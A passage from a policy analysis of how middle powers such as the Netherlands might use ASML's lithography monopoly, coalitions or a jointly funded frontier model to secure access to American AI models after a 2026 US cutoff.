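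The United States also restricted its own manufacturers first, which an American official said at the time showed allies that it had "skin in the game". Dylan considers this weak evidence of Dutch leverage, because Washington wanted the controls on American firms anyway and had agreed the timetable for the Dutch controls in advance. His strongest evidence is that no former US official he interviewed cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back tougher measures, and that they mostly cited the value of the alliance. This evidence comes from an administration that put unusual weight on allies, so it doesn't prove that a Dutch threat would have no effect now.

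### American control over a Dutch machine

US export rules normally apply to a foreign-made product only if American parts make up a minimum share of its value, often 25 per cent. In October 2023 the United States cut that share to zero for some ASML machines, so that a single American component brought a machine under the rules. The foreign direct product rule goes further by letting the Commerce Department control a product made abroad with American technology or software, even if the product contains no American parts. A Dutch machine could be covered, for example, because it contains a Taiwanese chip designed with American software.

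ASML could hardly avoid either rule. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, which paid for early research. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, using lasers from the German company Trumpf. ASML has another large research site in Connecticut.

These sites also make the rule enforceable. Unlike Clearview, which European regulators cannot reach, ASML has factories, staff and suppliers in the United States, the country that makes the rule. If ASML defied an American order, the US government could fine it, seize its assets or cut off its supply of parts, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

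### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill to tighten the controls on China and make allies adopt them. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions, extendable once by 90 days. If an ally refused, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions itself. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the Netherlands would have until the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension.

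The bill's biggest change concerns servicing. American toolmakers may not maintain equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML still can. The bill would stop ASML from doing so, including at every plant run by five named Chinese companies, among them Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026). Up to 9 billion dollars of sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is close to all of ASML's expected sales in China this year, which the company puts at about 20 per cent of its total, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (2026).

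The Dutch government has opposed the bill while trying to look like a reliable partner. On 23 June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on chips and AI, on a trip he made mainly to argue against the bill. The European Commission joined the same day (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The order cutting foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 was still in force then, but the Dutch priority in Washington was ASML's sales.

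The Dutch government has since hardened its language. The foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". If the bill passes, he plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026). On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill extremely unwise and said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami that month (Xinhua, *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions*, 2026).

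Supporters hoped to attach the ASML bill to the annual defence bill in December. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the ASML bill was too broad and might slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Dutch lobbying may have contributed to the delay, but that would have protected Dutch exports without giving the Netherlands any say over AI models.

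### What a Dutch threat would require

Suppose the Dutch government told the US government that it would stop deliveries of ASML's EUV machines until the United States promised not to cut off allies' access to frontier models without notice.

The Dutch government would first need a legal ground for withholding ASML's machines. EU rules already require a licence to export EUV machines to Taiwan or South Korea, and the government could refuse to grant one. But the accepted reasons for refusal concern matters like security, human rights and the risk that a buyer will pass the machine on, and don't include bargaining over AI. The government could argue that losing access to frontier models would weaken Dutch cyber defences, but a court might ask how withholding a machine from TSMC would help. World trade rules also prohibit most export restrictions, with an exception for essential security interests.

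The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument allows export restrictions, and would be a better basis for them if Washington had already used trade pressure against a European policy. But the Netherlands could not invoke it alone, and would need Germany's support in any case, because the German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf would lose orders as soon as ASML stopped building machines.

If the Netherlands blocked ASML's deliveries, the first companies to suffer would be TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, although neither they nor their governments decide who may use Claude. Blocking only deliveries to factories in the United States would spare those allies but leave most production of AI chips unaffected.

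ASML's losses would start at once. If about four-fifths of its third-quarter sales came from outside China, halting those sales would have cost it more than 9 billion euros in three months. Some of those sales would be delayed rather than permanently lost, because customers cannot buy EUV machines elsewhere. ASML's suppliers would have less protection. The company spent 16 billion euros on them in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

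The United States could then stop Cymer from sending light sources to Veldhoven, which would leave ASML unable to build EUV machines for anyone, even if the Dutch government changed its mind. Washington could also retaliate through tariffs, finance or military support. One of Dylan's interviewees said "it's hard to see the Dutch winning out" in such an exchange.

Dylan concludes that a middle power can use this kind of leverage only if it controls something the leading power cannot easily replace, would lose less from a cutoff than the leading power, and can withstand escalation for long enough. The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition through ASML. Whether it meets the second is arguable, because a halt would cost the American AI industry an enormous amount but would hurt a much larger share of the Dutch economy. It almost certainly could not meet the third alone.

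### New machines and installed machines

If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, the ones already in factories would keep working. Suppose chipmakers have 350 of them, an invented figure, and expect 85 more in 2027. A year without deliveries would leave them with 350 instead of 435, so their capacity would be about a fifth below plan but no lower than before. The shortfall would also take months to appear, because new machines have to be installed and adjusted before they make chips for sale. Frontier developers could keep training models on the chips they had, and would run into trouble only as their plans for larger data centres fell behind.

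Cutting off servicing would reduce chip output from machines already installed. ASML keeps engineers at its customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts, and some of that work requires skills that people learn only on the job. ChinaTalk cites experts who think advanced machines in China could all stop working within a year of losing foreign servicing. If they failed at a steady rate over that year, a quarter would be out of use after three months.

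ChinaTalk doubts that the collapse would be so complete. ASML's field engineers in China are mostly Chinese and could work for someone else, and Chinese suppliers might replace some parts, such as the lasers in DUV machines. ChinaTalk considers spare parts a bigger problem than labour, and says nobody knows how quickly the machines would fail.

If the Netherlands banned ASML from servicing machines in Taiwan, the EUV machines there might fail sooner than the DUV machines in China, because they are harder to maintain without ASML. But the Dutch government could not send inspectors to Taiwan to stop local engineers from working, and the United States could order Cymer to keep supplying parts from San Diego. The Netherlands would directly control only the parts, software and specialists that came from its own territory.

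Governments have given companies conflicting orders before. In 1982 the Reagan administration told American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered companies to resume, and Washington withdrew its sanctions a few months later. Europe won that dispute, but it was defending a project it wanted to build. For a service ban to succeed, the Netherlands would have to stop companies from doing profitable work that their customers and the US government both wanted done.

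### Japan's chemicals and Nexperia's chips

In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays. The two countries were in a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, though Japan cited security as its reason for the controls. Exports continued, but companies needed a licence for each contract. South Korea responded by supporting domestic suppliers. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) presents this response as an example of how coercion breaks up supply chains. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

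South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride, a chemical for etching and cleaning, much faster than it replaced the most advanced light-sensitive coatings. EUV machines would take longer to replace than either. ASML began investing in the technology in the mid-1990s, and chipmakers did not use it for mass production until around 2019. The United States could not build a substitute during a dispute of a few months, but a single Dutch threat would give Washington a reason to pay for one. The United States would start with Cymer's factory and the Energy Department's patents. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, likewise argues that limits on sales will make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster.

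The Nexperia dispute is a more direct warning for the Netherlands. The company, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and appliances. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take power over its main decisions, because he feared its management would move technology and production out of Europe. Within days China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers around the world faced shortages within weeks. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, after China had begun to allow some chip exports.

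Car factories keep small stocks and stop when a part runs out, so China's ban caused damage much faster than a halt in deliveries of new lithography machines would. The Dutch had legal power over Nexperia's head office but not over an essential step in its production. ASML depends on the United States in the same way, because it makes its light sources in California.

### The case for pooling chokepoints

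guywj, who wants middle powers to bargain together for access to frontier models, accepts that ASML has given the Netherlands almost no influence on its own, but argues that nobody has seriously tried a coalition. The post takes its list of possible contributions from an article that Judith Dada wrote after the Fable shutdown. The Netherlands would bring ASML, South Korea the high-speed memory that AI chips need, Japan other chipmaking equipment, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise. If the coalition failed, its members would have lost far less than by building a model together, and if it held, they could use the same organisation for a larger project later.

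Access is the usual aim, but a coalition could also ask for safety commitments, such as tests by members' own institutes before a model is released. These commitments might be easier to obtain than access to an unreleased model, because Washington and the developers would give up less.

Pooling leverage in a coalition would mainly help its members survive retaliation, which is Dylan's third condition and the one the Netherlands fails when acting alone. The United States would have to punish several allies at once, including some whose military bases it uses, and the members could compensate whichever of them lost most. Pooling would add little to the damage the coalition could do, because a chip factory needs both lithography machines and chemicals, and withholding either one would do almost as much damage as withholding both.

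It would have to hold together, though. Suppose a coalition of five needs every member, and each has an 80 per cent chance of resisting an American offer or threat. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would resist is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Members could improve these odds by agreeing in advance to share losses, but each would still know that the first to leave might get the best terms from Washington. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Britain have also joined Pax Silica, so the most likely members of the coalition have already promised to coordinate their chip supply chains with the country they would be trying to pressure.

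Their interests also differ. South Korea's memory makers need ASML's machines and sell to Nvidia, so a Dutch embargo would hurt them before it hurt any American developer. Energy and talent are poor chokepoints because developers can get both elsewhere. Liu proposes smaller groups of countries with complementary strengths in one field, such as optical components for AI chips, which draw on French, Israeli, Swedish and American companies. These groups would be easier to form, but Liu's example includes an American supplier. It also doesn't show that the governments could bargain together, only that their companies depend on each other.

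Even a united coalition would still struggle to make its threat credible, because carrying it out would damage its members' own most valuable industries. ChinaTalk doubts that allies would break with Washington over chip controls, since they did not do so over American threats to annex Greenland or the loss of Fable. That may underestimate the effect of repeated grievances, but to be believed, a government would have to show that it was ready to bear the losses, for example by setting aside money for ASML's suppliers.

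Chatham House recommends a less hostile approach, in which countries offer frontier companies their specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. Such an offer is more believable than a threat to stop production because both sides gain from keeping the deal. The current shortage of EUV machines would make earlier delivery valuable to chipmakers, and indirectly to developers waiting for chips. But ASML decides which customers it serves first, so the Dutch government would have to persuade it to favour certain customers for the sake of Dutch AI policy. As the Fable order showed, the Netherlands would also need a commitment from Washington as well as the developer.

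## Proposals for a frontier model owned by middle powers, and cheaper alternatives

A country that owned a frontier model could use it without the consent of a foreign company or government. Anton Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* days after the June 2026 order shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In it, he estimates that a group of allied democracies could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. He doesn't expect them to try, but his estimate makes the cheaper options easier to judge.

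### Leicht's earlier warnings

Leicht had previously argued, in *Import Imperatives*, that middle powers make a basic mistake when they recognise the importance of frontier AI and conclude that they should develop their own. He thought they lacked the capital, chips and energy. He worried most about national champions that never reach the frontier, because such projects fail slowly and ministers can answer each new shock by saying that the champion is working on it. He recommended long-term contracts with several American developers instead, with a weaker allied developer as a fallback.

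In that essay he called a complete cutoff a "nuclear option" because it would destroy the exporting country's credibility. In June the United States imposed one anyway, for domestic reasons and apparently without considering its allies.

The two essays do agree that an underfunded attempt at the frontier would waste money. *The Moonshot* makes an exception only if frontier models are decisive and American supply is unreliable. Leicht says some will read the essay as a plan and others as proof that the plan could never work. He still prefers access deals and closer ties with American industry.

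### The coalition and its budget

The first members would be the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they could be relied on to join because they depend so much on American security guarantees. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without getting full voting rights.

The project would work like a private laboratory, led by people with strong research records. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to carry messages between ministers and engineers, but officials would stay out of technical decisions. Governments would pay most of the early costs and own the company, as European states did with Airbus. A member that left early would lose what it had put in. Each government would have only a share of the influence, and the essay gives little detail on how members would settle a dispute, such as whether to delay a risky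 model.

| Item | Leicht's estimate over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | $275–300bn |
| Domestic political support, such as cheaper power for industry and payments to host regions | $80bn |
| Staff | $65bn |
| Buying up existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere | $25bn |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25bn |
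| Electricity and grid improvements | $13bn |
| American coding agents | $3bn |
| Total | $486–511bn |

Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off. He also expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to the summary of his June interview with Reed. At that rate, a project starting in December 2026 would cost about $600 billion.

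The original estimate averages $125 billion a year. Brookings expects capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $700 billion in 2026, so the project would spend a little less a year than the average for one of those companies.

Leicht considers such comparisons misleading, because these companies need computing power to serve billions of people and the project at first would not. That is fair, but money alone evidently doesn't put a company at the frontier. Meta is one of those five big spenders, and Leicht himself describes its AI laboratory as troubled.

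### Chips and American retaliation

Three million chips is far more than any middle power has planned to buy for one project. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations are funding Noetra to develop AI for robots and industry. Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, less than 1 per cent of three million.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin School, is more optimistic. It argues that the computing capacity these countries have, have planned or could soon obtain is probably enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. Much of Leicht's budget pays for keeping up, since it covers a laboratory's experiments and internal coding agents as well as its training runs. Governments have begun to share some machines. Canada is joining the EU's supercomputer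 network, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026).

The United States could stop the project by banning chip exports to it. If Nvidia delivered at a steady rate, a ban after 18 months would leave the project with about 1.1 million of its 3 million chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members would respond to a ban by withholding chipmaking equipment and materials. He hopes that Nvidia, which needs those inputs and likes having many customers, would then lobby Washington to allow sales to continue.

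He is right that this demand is more modest than most, because it asks Washington only to let an American company keep selling. But without Japan and South Korea, the shield would depend mainly on ASML, and the Dutch government has struggled even to protect ASML's exports. The shield also offers little protection outside AI. Leicht told Reed that no clever AI policy could deal with tariffs or an end to intelligence sharing, and that countries would need more geopolitical weight.

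### Talent and electricity

Leicht wants to recruit about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff, mostly from American laboratories. He calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage", because they would bring their former employers' methods with them.

Engineers who joined the project could face serious legal risk. American law allows up to ten years in prison for stealing trade secrets and up to 15 if the theft benefits a foreign government, which could apply here because foreign governments would own the project. Engineers could use their general skills, but prosecutors might investigate them if they brought anything more specific.

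The staff budget looks generous. Leicht allows $40 billion over four years for the 3,000 technical staff, or about $3.3 million per person per year. He allows $10 billion for the 150 senior researchers, but at his suggested $5–8 million a year each, they would cost $3–4.8 billion over the same period.

The project would find it harder to get access to American coding agents than to recruit people. Frontier laboratories already use these agents for much of their work, and Leicht notes that Anthropic restricts the use of its best models for developing rival ones. The project would therefore depend on American AI until it had a good coding model of its own.

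His electricity figure seems low. The data centres would draw 5–6 gigawatts. At full load, 5.5 gigawatts comes to

5.5 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 48 terawatt-hours a year,

which is roughly what Portugal uses. At $60 per megawatt-hour that would cost $2.9 billion, so Leicht's $3 billion for running costs would cover about one year at full power. The error hardly matters in a budget of $500 billion. Delay would matter more, because new data centres in parts of Europe wait years for a grid connection. Leicht replies that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months in 2022. Germany did that in an emergency that voters could feel in their heating bills, though, and few voters feel the lack of a European frontier model.

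### Political commitment

The EU, Canada and Australia could afford $125 billion, which is about half a per cent of their combined annual output of roughly $25 trillion. But political support might not last the four years, because most members would hold a national election in that time and Leicht expects AI to become less popular. The EU would also find it hard to raise its share, because its long-term budget needs unanimity among member states and Brookings expects opponents to challenge joint borrowing in court.

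European governments have agreed to a much smaller project. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. It combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have committed €800 million over five years to the non-profit laboratory (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

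A billion euros is about 0.2 per cent of Leicht's estimate. It could pay for good research, which might lead to a cheaper training method, but not for years of competition with OpenAI. Leicht thinks the search for new methods deserves some funding, though he expects the richest laboratories to find them first.

### China's closed market

China already has much of the independence that Leicht's project is meant to provide. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public in China to respect "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Article 20 requires the internet regulator to arrange technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. Even Apple needed a local partner to offer AI on iPhones sold in China, and Alibaba confirmed in February 2025 that it would supply it. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse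 to serve users in China.

In the bargaining model, China loses little by blocking ChatGPT because its people have good domestic substitutes. It can also compel the companies that make those substitutes to follow its rules. But closing its market gives China no influence over how OpenAI trains a model.

Brookings describes Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain, while Leicht thinks open models in general are usually a generation behind. The gap can be wide on particular tasks. In the British and American tests of July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did far worse at hacking than the best closed models.

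The gap in resources is much larger. China has about a fifth as much AI computing capacity as the United States, according to the Tony Blair Institute. The 2026 Stanford AI Index, cited by Brookings, puts American private investment in AI in 2025 at almost $286 billion, more than 23 times China's reported total. However, the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding.

These figures are a problem for Leicht's argument, because Chinese developers have stayed near the frontier with far less computing power. He would answer that they rely on distilling American models. If Washington kept the best of these secret, Chinese companies could no longer distil them and would probably fall further behind.

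Other states can't easily copy China's position. China spent two decades building the technical means to filter foreign websites, and companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance grew behind that filter in a market of over a billion internet users. European businesses already depend on American cloud services, so a sudden ban on those services would hurt them long before local companies could provide replacements. A democracy would also have to defend the censorship, and Brazil's fines for using a VPN to reach X drew objections within days.

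### Cheaper options

How much a country loses by using a less capable model depends on the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) call the "frontier premium" in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. If the gap is small, a free Chinese model may be enough. If it is large and progress is fast, they expect the United States to restrict its best models more aggressively.

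| Option | Access to capable AI | Enforcement power | Influence over development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in exchange for access | Better terms, but no protection from an American order | More foreign assets within reach | Little |
| Open-weight model run locally | Permanent, for the version downloaded | Over local operators | Over the state's own copy |
| European developer | Fairly secure, but behind the frontier | Strong over that developer | Over that developer's models |
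| Sovereign cloud contract | Protects data more than supply | Strong over the cloud operator | None |
| Public procurement | Depends on the contract | Contract terms only | Some, if orders are large |

**Data centres in exchange for access.** A country offers land, electricity and permits, and the developer promises it computing capacity or access to models. OpenAI's Stargate projects abroad are the closest examples, but Leicht notes that most are too limited to supply a whole economy. Chatham House thinks energy could be the main constraint on AI by 2030, even for the United States, and may give middle powers more leverage than any other input to AI. The Gulf states have cheap fuel, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cold climates that reduce the cost of cooling. But competition among these countries will weaken each one's bargaining position.

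A good contract can protect a country from sudden price rises and from a developer moving scarce capacity to other customers, but not from a US export order, which binds an American developer wherever its servers are. Seizing the data centre might not help, because the developer could erase or encrypt the model.

The data centre makes the AI developer easier to fine, but only if the developer owns the site rather than renting it. By Leicht's figures, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, more than a hundred times the largest fine the EU could have imposed on OpenAI in 2026 under the AI Act. However, a government that relies on the site for its own AI may be reluctant to fine the developer.

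The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole approach in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She objects that Europe would hand out permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks and end up more dependent on American companies. Her objection to subsidies is strong, because the country pays at the start and the promised access may fail just when it is needed. A country that charges full price for power and land risks much less.

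**Running open-weight models locally** is the cheapest protection against a cutoff. No foreign government can switch off a local copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight large AI chips. A ministry could use one such server for a modest number of staff, though a whole country would need many more.

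Access to the next version is less certain, and Leicht asks whether Chinese companies will keep giving models away once other countries depend on them. The state can fine-tune its copy, but it has no say in how Moonshot AI trains the next one. It can regulate the local companies that run the model. Having a substitute also makes its threat to block ChatGPT more believable.

*Three theses on AI value capture*, published on the group blog Silicon Continent, proposes that middle powers pay for a shared open model that stays one or two steps behind the frontier. This would keep the market competitive and remove the dependence on Chinese generosity. But Leicht says in an 80,000 Hours transcript that he expects American opposition, since developers would have only about four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it.

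**European developers.** France and the EU can regulate Mistral as directly as Washington can regulate OpenAI. But Mistral is less independent than its nationality suggests. According to Brookings, it increasingly relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for finance and customers. In December, Mistral and ASML agreed to build computing capacity in Europe, according to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News).

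A company's ownership can also change. Chatham House calls Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind, for over $500 million, a cautionary tale. Canada seems to have learned from such cases and is buying a stake in Cohere, a Toronto company that makes models for businesses and governments (Digital Journal, *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty*, 2026). Cohere had agreed in September to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha, pending regulators' approval (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026).

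A stake gives a government some say over that company, but none over frontier AI development unless the company reaches the frontier. Leicht worries most that governments will then force their own offices and businesses to use a worse product. Such a mandate would do more harm than a subsidy, which wastes only money, because it would make every user less productive.

**Sovereign cloud contracts** keep data on servers under local law, and sometimes under local ownership. *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's cloud act defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, but that nobody has tested this definition. A strict reading could exclude Cohere, even though Canada is an ally and shares Europe's worries. Ownership matters because American companies must hand over data to US authorities even when they store it abroad.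 But a European cloud running Claude would still lose it if the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw it. The contract secures supply only if the operator can keep using the model without the developer.

**Public procurement.** A government can require an AI supplier to give notice before withdrawing a model, let it move its data elsewhere, or share safety test results. It can stop paying if the supplier refuses. Brookings wants middle powers to buy from one another's companies under binding agreements, which would give those companies steady revenue and data from real use. World trade rules on procurement would limit how far these governments could favour their own suppliers, except where security is at stake.

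Buying from a frontier developer gives a government limited influence over it. Anthropic lost US federal business rather than accept the Pentagon's terms, so a smaller customer such as the Dutch health ministry is unlikely to get Anthropic to change how it trains its models.

### The case for managed interdependence

Chatham House and Brookings both accept that middle powers will keep depending on others, and they propose ways to make this less dangerous. Chatham House's recommended approaches include specialising in one part of the AI supply chain and aligning with one of the two superpowers. Alignment gives a country quick access to good models but leaves it exposed to that superpower's later decisions.

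Brookings calls its version "modular sovereignty". Middle powers would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, testing and computing centres, and each would control how it uses the results. They would also stockpile chips and keep open-weight models in reserve. They would focus mainly on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where Europe, Japan and South Korea have useful data and engineering. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings advises concentrating on customers who care who controls the system rather than competing on price.

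This strategy is also expensive. Brookings expects it to cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide tens of billions. The EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, and hopes to attract €20 billion more. But unlike Leicht's project, this strategy would still be worthwhile if it were only half finished. A hospital system that works on any supplier's model, for example, is useful even if Europe never trains a frontier model.

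The argument for interdependence is that the United States needs foreign lithography machines, memory chips and materials as much as its allies need American models, so both sides have reason for restraint. Leicht doubts that such incentives restrain the current administration. The June order supports his view, because officials cut off allies without weighing what those allies supplied. The order's quick reversal is weaker evidence that the incentives work, since the order was also hurting Americans and may have been reversed for that reason.

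The US government may not tolerate even the modest version. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica. Under the draft, as quoted by Brookings, members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a project shared by Europe, Japan and South Korea, all of which have joined Pax Silica. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.
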